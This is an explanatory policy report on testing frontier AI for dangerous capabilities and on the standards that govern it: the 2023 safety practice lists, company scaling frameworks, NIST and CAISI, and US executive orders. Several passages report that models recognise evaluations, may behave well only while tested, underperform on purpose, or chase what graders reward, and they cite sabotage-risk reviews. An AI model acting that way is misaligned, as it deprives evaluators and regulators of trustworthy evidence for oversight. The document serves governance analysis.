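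Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) later described the work in full in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They made four agents by connecting language models to software tools, and gave the agents 12 tasks. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) describes the tasks as ranging from simple text retrieval to fine-tuning another language model. The agents could complete only the easiest tasks. These failures were informative because a system able to survive on its own should manage almost all of the tasks. However, the released GPT-4 did better than the pre-release version. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results put no upper limit on the risk, and a regulator would have needed one.

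Developers know best how to get the most out of their own models, which makes independent testing harder. The same team also tested Claude. Anthropic had expected this to be straightforward, but it took a great deal of Anthropic engineers' time. After reading the final report, Anthropic thought it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if they had told it more about their methods. Auditors withhold such details so that the company cannot prepare for the test. Anthropic's complaint is probably fair, though a company under audit has an interest in making it.

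A standard could specify how much effort testers must make rather than which prompts they must use. For example, it might require a minimum number of expert hours and a stated computing budget for drawing out each capability, and let testers adapt their methods to the model. Apollo suggested measuring how much computing power it takes to get a dangerous behaviour for the first time, but only as a research idea. Mouton and colleagues thought an excessive focus on standardisation could produce "brittle solutions", which work against the listed threats but fail against an attacker who thinks of something else.

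### Write the rules early, or wait?

Some of the people who knew these weaknesses best did not want governments to wait for the science to mature. Shevlane and colleagues explained why tests for extreme risks might miss them, but in the same paper they asked policymakers to require outside audits and to build such tests into the rules on deployment. Apollo Research told NIST that clear guidance and standards would help smaller companies compete and make investment less risky. Without a common rule, each developer chooses its own test, decides how much effort to put into it and sets its own limit. A dangerous model could also arrive before the science matures.

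The main argument for waiting is that a bad test is hard to remove from the law. US workplaces still have chemical exposure limits that are half a century old, and AI tests go out of date much faster than toxicology. The 2023 survey called the evaluation of models as agents "in its infancy". On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites, the best agent built on GPT-4 completed only 10.59% of the tasks. Anyone who had based a safety limit on that agent's performance would soon have had to revise it.

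A legal test also gives developers a reason to train their models to pass it. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Developers can also train a model on the test by accident, if the questions appear online and end up in the training data. Keeping some questions private helps, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good. A company that has passed an official test will also cite it in its defense when something goes wrong, even if the test was poor.

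In early 2024 these were strong arguments against a performance standard with a pass mark, but much weaker ones against a process standard, which doesn't need a finished measure. A process standard could have required a developer to test the version it meant to release, test again after any major change, run tests with the safeguards removed, and record the prompts, tools and hours used. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a minimum period for testing before release, including a minimum time for outside researchers to work with the model. The standard could also have required the developer to explain in writing why the results justified a release. All of this was possible with the science of the time, and NIST has since drafted testing guidance that covers some of it.

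A developer could still have met all these requirements with a weak test, but the regulator could have seen from the records how weak it was.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Evidence about biological weapons changed quickly after the two studies of January 2024. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing such weapons. This doesn't show that RAND's earlier study was wrong about the models of 2023. The two are hard to compare because the newer paper relies on examples of what newer models can do, without a comparison group of teams. A law that had relied on the earlier result would have been out of date within about two years.

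Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI thought some successors of its o3 model would reach the "high" risk class for biology in the company's safety framework. OpenAI then put ChatGPT Agent in that class, which, according to *Risky Business* from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, meant it saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI had no definitive proof of such help and acted as a precaution. In an earlier post on biology, it had called it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. This is a reasonable way to act on weak measurements, but it leaves the decision to the company's judgment, and a competitor with the same results could decide differently.

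Tests have become cheaper to repeat. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes software that grades the laboratory instructions models write, developed because testing with human experts is slow and costly. Two laboratories can run such software and compare results fairly easily. However, it grades instructions for common techniques that stand in for dangerous ones, and it involves no human user. Its results are therefore less closely linked to harm, which is why OpenAI had chosen human participants in 2024.

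A newer problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised tests of its alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Shevlane and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2023, when it was mostly theoretical.

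A model's ability to recognise tests undermines them in a way that larger samples and stricter protocols cannot fix. The model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards, or may do worse than it could on a task that would reveal a dangerous skill. Two laboratories could then get the same reassuring but wrong result. In July 2026 Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models increases their tendency to seek whatever they believe the grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour was falling, and Apollo asked whether models were becoming better aligned or only better at satisfying the grader.

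Partly for such reasons, the leading developers have begun to combine test results with other evidence in a written argument about risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not zero risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and a METR review alongside the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then extended this kind of work to several companies, with a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

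The reviewer's access matters a great deal. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received an unredacted copy and other non-public material. It also had its own evidence, including estimates of the length of software task the model could complete. A standard can require this sort of access, but the reviewer's judgment is much harder to standardise because there is no formula for weighing test scores against security measures, monitoring and the company's explanations.

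Outside reviewers have at least been willing to disagree with developers. In a second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research.

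## What did the lists of safety practices of late 2023 supply?

A process standard for frontier AI was feasible in 2023, and four lists of steps it might have included appeared between July and October of that year. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups, issued guidance for developers. The UK government compiled safety processes for its AI summit, and the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, adopted a code of conduct. The lists cover much the same topics, but few of their items are specific enough for an outsider to check.

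### What experts had already agreed on

Much of the lists' content was uncontroversial before they came out. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts in April and May 2023 on what the leading laboratories should do, and published the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Of the 92 people they invited, 51 replied (55.4%). Anderljung and colleagues cited this survey in support of their starting list.

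Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and a majority agreed with every practice but one. Risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9, followed by outside audits of models, restrictions on use and red-teaming at 1.8. The least popular practice was telling other laboratories before releasing a powerful model (0.4), which only 16 of the 38 people who rated it supported. Avoiding large jumps in capability scored 0.6 and drew the most disagreement (16.2%), but Anderljung and colleagues included it in their own list two months later.

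Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI laboratories. Laboratory staff gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36), but giving the three groups equal weight would lower the overall average only to about 1.35. The selection of respondents is probably a bigger reason for caution, because the team picked people with a record in AI safety and governance and acknowledged a likely bias towards experts its members already knew.

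The wording also made agreement easy. 92% agreed that laboratories should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", without having to say which capabilities would be dangerous enough. Schuett and colleagues suspected that more specific statements would have found less support. Respondents also spent too little time on each statement to work out how a company would carry it out. They took a median of 11 minutes over the whole survey, or between 13 and 22 seconds per statement, depending on how many of the optional ones they answered.

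Participants at a workshop during the survey discussed obstacles to best practices, some of which had little to do with drafting. A laboratory might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same, but an agreement among rivals could raise competition concerns. Companies also worried that if they disclosed risks, plaintiffs would use the disclosures against them in court.

### How the four lists came about

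The White House commitments were written quickly. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met Vice President Kamala Harris in early May 2023. On 21 July, those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, agreed to a text the Biden administration had brokered. If the drafting began with the May meeting, it took about eleven weeks. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

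The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments by AI companies. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming of new models, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and harms such as discrimination, and they promised to publish reports on their safety tests. The security commitment is the most exact. It limits access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it, which an inspector could check against a staff list. It also requires companies to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", but lets them decide how secure that is.

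Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. The testing promises didn't apply to the models people were using at the time. The text also gives no measure of overall power, so a company could dispute whether its next model was covered.

None of the commitments requires a company to report accidents or to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. The companies intended to keep them in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023) noted that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold companies to the commitments. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the government would use every lever it had but also needed legislation.

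Partnership on AI began work on its guidance in April 2023 with the main American developers and with research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the survey team was based. It released *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) for public comment on 24 October and accepted comments until mid-January 2024. The guidance has 22 guidelines, and how many apply to a developer depends on how capable its model is and how widely it releases it. All 22 apply to a frontier model released with restricted access. Partnership on AI described them as a framework for further work, "not intended as a comprehensive set of instructions for implementation".

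An expanded version, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), divides each guideline into baseline and recommended practices. Some are demanding. Before development begins, a company should disclose how it plans to test the model, and ideally write a "safety case" explaining why the model is safe enough to develop. It should also have criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a model, though it chooses those criteria itself.

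The British list is the most detailed of the four. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) reports that the Technology Secretary asked leading companies in September 2023 to publish their safety policies, and that their answers came out on 27 October with the government's own list. The summit at Bletchley Park opened five days later. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine processes, and many of the companies had already accepted six of them in the White House commitments.

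The most important addition is "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how much risk is too much and which safeguards each level of risk requires. It then prepares to pause development or release if a model reaches a level before the safeguards for it are in place.

The government wanted companies to define these thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. A performance standard needs thresholds of this kind. But the government conceded that, because the science of evaluation was so young, no set of tests was likely to detect every identified risk reliably enough. It suggested setting thresholds low, so that a company would have safeguards ready well before its model became dangerous. However, it required none of this. It called the list a "potential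 menu" and thought companies were best placed to decide which items applied to them.

The G7 code took about five months to produce. The "Hiroshima AI Process" began in May 2023, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*, and leaders endorsed the finished code on 30 October in a statement (G7, 2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, and parts of it follow the White House commitments almost word for word. Both texts say that developers should consider how their systems can "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development, and that hacking skills "could also have useful defensive applications".

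The G7 added nuclear risks, information sharing about incidents, and support for international technical standards. Its code qualifies many of the actions with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible", but one much stricter sentence states that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights. The code does not define "substantial", so almost any company could claim to comply.

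The lists were not independent, which weakens their overlap as evidence of consensus. The British and G7 lists both include material from the White House, and the large American developers contributed to at least three of the four. Markus Anderljung was lead author on "Frontier AI Regulation", co-wrote the survey and was a member of Partnership on AI's working group.

### Where the lists differ

The table covers six practices that a frontier safety standard would probably need. The Partnership on AI column uses the more detailed 2024 version.

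| Practice | White House | Partnership on AI | UK government | G7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Partly, through red-teaming | Yes | Yes, and before training | Yes |
| Dangerous capability tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, at several stages | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| Outside testing | Yes, by outside red-teamers | Yes, with "sufficient" access and time | Yes, with details of access | Yes, without details of access |
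| Security of model weights | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, as protection against leaks | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes, for critical incidents | Yes, including near misses | Yes, in general terms |
| Thresholds for stopping | No | Partly; the company sets criteria for withholding or retiring a model | Yes; the company sets them | No; only a general rule against "substantial risks" |

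The lists agree most on testing and security, which the companies were already doing to some extent. They differ most on incident reports and pausing, where compliance could embarrass a company or prevent a product launch. The White House text omits both, even though 96% of the survey's respondents had supported reporting accidents and near misses, and 92% had supported pausing. The respondents spoke only for themselves, but nearly half worked at laboratories. Many laboratory staff therefore seem to have been willing to accept more than their employers promised in July 2023.

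### What an auditor would need

All four lists include outside testing. In Partnership on AI's version, a developer should give external evaluators "sufficient model access, computational resources, and time" before release. Suppose an auditor visits a company that has just released a model, and the company produces a contract with a testing firm and the firm's report. The auditor can confirm that some outside testing took place, but the guideline doesn't settle whether it was good enough:

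- The firm may have tested an early version, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release.
- The company may have chosen the firm, paid it and kept a veto over what it published.
- The testers may have seen the model only with its safeguards on, and had no chance to fine-tune it.
- They may have had three days or three months.
- The report may describe worrying results without anyone having agreed beforehand which results should delay the release.

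The outside team that tested GPT-4's autonomy before release, for example, saw only early versions of the model. OpenAI could have called that access sufficient and a critic could have disagreed, and an auditor could not have used the guideline to decide who was right.

The UK government filled some of these gaps. It wanted outside evaluators to be able to fine-tune the model, examine versions without safeguards and, where possible, study the filters and other software around it. It also wanted companies to let the evaluators share their results, with some exceptions. But it too asked only for "sufficient time", and it said that evaluators should be independent without saying who may pay them.

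A rule that an auditor could check might work as follows (the figures are invented). At least 20 working days before release, the developer gives access to two organisations in which it has no financial interest. They can test and fine-tune both the version it plans to release and a copy without safeguards. The developer logs their access and publishes their conclusions unedited, except for details that would help an attacker. If it changes the weights after the tests, the testers get five more days.

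The auditor could check most of that with a calendar, the contracts and the log. The number of days would be harder to settle, since nobody in 2023 could have shown that 20 was enough, and a company in a hurry would have argued for five. Someone with authority would have had to choose a number, and none of the four lists contains one. Even then, the rule would only establish that the testing took place. A rule about which results should stop a release would need agreed limits, which evaluation science had not yet produced.

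### From the lists to company policies and law

The idea of thresholds advanced further than the others in the lists. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, as METR's *Published company policies* records, so at least one company had a policy of this kind before the UK government recommended it. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments made the idea an international commitment, when 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) describes these as building on the White House commitments and the G7 code.

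AGORA's archive of AI policy documents has the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). One paragraph restates all eight White House commitments as current best practice. The new material is about risk thresholds. Each company must state at what point a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose that point, give examples, and describe how it will keep the risk below that level. If it cannot keep the risk that low, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

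The Seoul text was an advance on the White House text, which included no conditions under which a company would stop. But under the Seoul text, companies still set their own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". Its requirement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" is weaker than the British test of several observers reaching the same answer. It also omits incident reporting, which three of the four earlier lists included. In the British announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

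Most of the large developers published frameworks, though METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without one in December 2025. The frameworks are much more specific than the 2023 lists, and link particular capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, to particular safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them with international standards on risk management. It found that the frameworks often did not explain why the company had chosen a threshold, or what a test result implied about how likely or severe the harm would be. An auditor needs both explanations to judge whether a threshold is in the right place. General risk standards call for this reasoning, but they were not written with frontier AI in mind.

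Companies can also revise their frameworks much faster than a formal body revises a standard. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, while ISO reviews its standards every five years. Frequent revision suits a field that changes quickly. But it requires an auditor to establish which version applied on the day of a release, and it lets a company move a threshold as one of its models approaches it.

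*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found their commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done it. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would still have scored only 54%, though that is three times the median.

Like Anderljung and colleagues, the survey team had described company practice becoming law in much the same way, by first passing through standards bodies. Thresholds largely skipped those bodies. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice asks its signatories for one too. California also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, which the Seoul commitments had not. Its law makes a company's framework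 enforceable against it, but the company still sets the thresholds.

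## Could NIST write the standards?

The 2023 lists left out the numbers an auditor would need. In the United States, NIST was the obvious agency to supply them. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and most of its work is still measurement. Its scientists keep official time, sell materials with certified properties that laboratories use to check their instruments, and test products such as face recognition software. NIST also writes guidance and brings companies, academics and other agencies together to settle technical questions.

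NIST cannot regulate AI companies. Its closest equivalent to a rule is the Federal Information Processing Standard, which federal agencies must follow in their own computer systems once the Commerce Secretary approves it. Some state laws now give NIST texts legal consequences for private developers.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, which is NIST's main text on AI. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 and gave NIST two years to finish the framework. NIST asked for comments that July, published a concept paper in December and two full drafts in 2022, and held three workshops. It released the final version on 26 January 2023, a few weeks late.

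NIST can work faster than that. In February 2013 President Obama ordered a framework for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, and NIST published it exactly a year later. That job was easier, because companies already had many security standards and the framework mostly organised them.

The AI framework had much less to organise, and its text is very general. It groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), which list just over 70 outcomes for an organisation to aim for. One outcome is that a system has been shown to be safe, with any remaining risk within the organisation's own tolerance. NIST does not specify that tolerance, and the same wording applies to a frontier model and to software that schedules hospital appointments.

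Suppose two developers find that their models give a novice some real help with a biological weapon. One considers any such help intolerable and holds its model back, while the other considers a small amount acceptable and releases its model. Both have followed the framework, provided they went through its steps.

The framework is this general partly because Congress had asked for a voluntary framework that any organisation could use, and partly because of bad timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before the framework came out, and the text contains almost nothing specific to models of that kind. NIST set up a public working group on generative AI in June 2023 to start filling the gap.

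### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it gave NIST a long list of tasks with short deadlines. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, a set of slides by NIST's chief AI adviser, lists the due dates. The items closest to frontier safety fell due on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order:

- a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI;
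- a companion to NIST's guidance on secure software development, covering generative AI and powerful general-purpose models;
- guidelines for red-teaming;
- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with environments to test them in.

Work on privacy techniques, on labelling AI-generated content and on promoting standards abroad had other deadlines, running to January 2025.

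The order would also have given NIST's red-teaming guidelines some legal weight. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations were to report their red-teaming results to the government, and once the guidelines existed, those results had to come from tests based on them. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation for this reporting in September 2024 but never completed it. Even a completed rule would have required companies only to report their results, not to pass the tests.

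Two days after Biden signed the executive order, the government announced at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. NIST (2023) said it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" in carrying out the order, and invited organisations to join a consortium to help.

NIST largely met the July deadline. It published final versions of both companion documents on the day they were due, along with free software for testing models against attacks. It only partly completed the red-teaming item, because its guidelines on misuse (AI 800-1) were still a first draft.

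| NIST text | Ordered | First public draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework | February 2013 | October 2013 | February 2014 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2021 | March 2022 | January 2023 |
| Generative AI profile | October 2023 | April 2024 | July 2024 |
| Secure software companion | October 2023 | April 2024 | July 2024 |
| Misuse guidelines (AI 800-1) | October 2023 | July 2024 | None found; second draft January 2025 |

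Nine months is quick for a government document that goes through public comment. Formal standards bodies usually take much longer, so speed was not NIST's main weakness in 2024.

The companion for generative AI, usually called the generative AI profile, describes 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions to manage them. The risks include false statements by chatbots, environmental damage, copyright infringement and, in one entry, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The profile is useful to a bank that wants to install a chatbot, but beyond advising developers to check for dangers, it offers little help in deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release. It remains available as voluntary guidance, although the order is no longer in force. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation,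 diversity and climate change from the framework the profile is based on.

### The guidelines on misuse

AI 800-1 was much closer to a frontier safety standard. Its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets seven objectives: identify the risk of misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor misuse afterwards, and disclose how the company manages the risk. For each objective, it lists suggested practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and the records that would show a company had done so.

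Before training a model that might help with biological weapons, a developer would study what similar models on the market can do. It would then write a "threat profile" identifying the likely attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm that could follow. Next it would estimate how much risk the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, and match safeguards to the capabilities it expects. If safety depended on keeping the model secret, the developer should build it only after reducing the risk of theft enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rose.

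Testers would test the model during training, after training, and again once it was part of a product. They should draw out the model's best performance with better prompts, extra software and further training, and allow for any gap between their resources and an attacker's. A red team would then try to get round the safeguards. The developer should choose the team's members partly for their independence and tell them at least as much about the model as an attacker could learn.

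This covers much of what a process standard could have required given the science of early 2024. The best part is the record-keeping. For each red-team exercise, the company would record who took part, what they knew, how long they had and what access they got. It would also describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

However, the draft sets no minimum for any of these things and does not specify which results should stop a release. Companies may meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate", and they weigh the risk against their own tolerances, as in the older framework. The institute called the methods "still nascent". It also limited the guidelines to deliberate misuse, which excluded accidents and, in effect, the danger of a model escaping human control.

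Comments on the two drafts raised different concerns. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it could not yet give technical guidance on carrying them out. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed risk thresholds first among its five requested changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) pointed out that the guidelines would not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination, but thought the narrow scope understandable. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that favours open models, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Public comment should work this way, though groups with paid staff can take part more easily.

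NIST released the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 15 January 2025 and gave the public until 15 March to respond. But on 20 January President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. NIST could still have finished the guidelines, because the draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act as a basis, which a president cannot revoke. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner 2024, updated March 2026) describes the project as still active in August 2025, but NIST appears never to have produced a final version.

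### Money, staff and buildings

The safety institute had very little money. In January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), four senators led by Chuck Schumer asked for $10 million to set it up, and Congress allowed up to that amount. The British government had already announced an initial £100 million (about $125 million at the time) for its own institute. The American figure covered a single year, so the two are not quite comparable, but the gap in annual budgets was also large. By November 2026, the American centre still had about an eighth as much as its British counterpart.

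Detecting a doubling in novices' success at a dangerous task would require a 400-person trial. If each participant worked for 80 hours, as RAND's study allowed, and cost an assumed $100 an hour, their time alone would cost roughly $3.2 million. One trial of one model in one field would therefore use nearly a third of the $10 million annual budget, before paying anyone to design the trial or grade the results.

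NIST as a whole has far more to spend. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* puts its funding at roughly $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, but this also pays for work as varied as fire research and atomic clocks. Congress has given NIST less than it requested every year since fiscal 2022. The article also cites a February 2023 government audit that found NIST struggled to recruit technical specialists, partly because private companies paid better. The problem is worst in frontier AI, where the best candidates can earn several times a civil service salary at the companies whose models NIST wants to test.

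NIST's teams were small. Tabassi's slides list 12 people, some of them students or outside associates, working on ARIA, NIST's programme for testing how AI systems affect people in realistic use. A separate challenge on generative AI had a team of six. However, the safety institute recruited from the leading laboratories and had offices in San Francisco and Washington.

NIST's buildings were also in poor shape. A National Academies committee reported in 2023 that the agency had put off more than $800 million of maintenance, and The Washington Post described leaking roofs, black mould and power failures in March 2024. This probably mattered less for AI than the headlines suggested, since people can test a language model from any office with a good connection and enough rented computing power. But the disrepair suggests that Congress had neglected the agency it now depended on.

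The consortium was supposed to make up for some of these shortages. It had more than 200 members when it started in February 2024 and over 280 by June. NIST asked members for expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure and space for visiting researchers. The members included the main AI developers, so the companies whose conduct the guidelines would cover were also supplying the resources NIST needed to write them.

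Some lawmakers disliked the idea of relying on outsiders. In December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about research funding at the new institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023). They feared that NIST would fund outside groups without an open competition, in a field where they thought too much research had not received proper scientific review. They were at least as concerned about research groups as about companies.

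The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of experts that advises the president, reached a similar conclusion that month. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) welcomed the consortium but recommended that the institute itself lead the most sensitive and important work. The committee said this would require "hard funding" for full-time researchers and computing power. The $10 million that followed was well short of the research budgets the committee offered as models, most of which were around $100 million a year or more.

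### Why NIST still looked like a good choice

The advisory committee nevertheless thought NIST was the right place for the institute, because it was neutral and had a worldwide reputation for sound standards. NIST's testing record supports that view. It has evaluated face recognition software for over two decades, using images that developers have not seen. In a study published in 2019, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many made more false matches for some racial groups than for others. Developers kept submitting their software even though NIST publishes the results by name.

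This is close to what frontier safety needs. An independent laboratory with private test data could make companies' results comparable. It could also keep dangerous test questions secret and draw on government specialists who know what real weapons programmes involve. Few companies have such specialists, and AI 800-1 lists scarce expertise in biological and chemical weapons among the obstacles to good testing.

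NIST's lack of power to fine companies helps it, because they may be more willing to show it unreleased models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

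But access that depends on developers' goodwill can also make an agency cautious. If NIST wrote a strict standard and a state or Congress made it binding, a developer could refuse to renew its agreement, and NIST would lose much of what it needed to keep the standard up to date. There is no good evidence that this fear affected AI 800-1, though any effect would be hard to detect. A law requiring developers to give NIST access would remove the problem, but it would also make NIST look more like a regulator.

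NIST's neutrality was never complete either. In 2013, leaked documents led cryptographers to conclude that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had adopted as a standard. NIST later withdrew it. Political attacks on NIST's AI work began months before Biden left office. In a September 2024 letter to the head of RAND, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz referred to NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" and argued that the executive order would protect powerful, established AI companies. Above all, NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can fire, so its independence has depended on custom and on presidents mostly having little interest in measurement.

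### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and assigned it to develop voluntary standards, with national security as the priority. CAISI was also to resist what the administration saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

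CAISI continued testing models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek behind American ones in performance and security. That may well have been true, but Lutnick used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI, and a foreign government would have had reason to wonder whether CAISI would have published an equally bad report on an American model as readily.

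The consortium changed more slowly. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members, and refocused it on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. Its earlier working groups had covered risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Its six new task groups cover more varied subjects, from documentation templates to language models for intelligence analysis. One group restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, the subject closest to the dangers that worried people in 2023.

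Another group is writing a "zero draft" on testing AI systems. A zero draft is a proposed standard that NIST makes as complete as it can, with outside contributors, and then submits to private standards organisations to finish. This suits an agency that is good at drafting but cannot impose the result. However, NIST's text then goes through a second, slower process, in which the people voting on it can weaken it.

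CAISI had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed one and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, July 2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting director.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. NIST has only a consulting role.

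The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, officials cannot use this section to require a licence or approval before release.

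An earlier draft had a preview period of 90 days. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry" in BGR (2026), but noted that the government would still set the standard for what counts as a covered model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that no standard is defined for deciding which models are covered. The record is also classified, so developers have little room to challenge such a decision.

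The classified benchmarks are a kind of performance measure, which NIST had never produced for frontier models, and someone outside the companies sets the threshold. In that respect the order went further than AI 800-1. But crossing the threshold only makes a model eligible for a voluntary preview, and the process covers only hacking, so a model that helped with biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Secrecy also prevents the benchmarks from becoming a standard in the usual sense, since outside auditors, other countries and most developers cannot read them or repeat the tests.

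The White House understandably turned to the NSA, which knows more about hacking than NIST does and already has the secure facilities. But the NSA is a poor choice for writing a public standard, especially after the random number generator affair. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early July, officials were negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks and timelines for releases, and who would get access to new models at home and abroad. The companies were thus helping to settle terms that NIST was supposed to draft in public under Biden's order.

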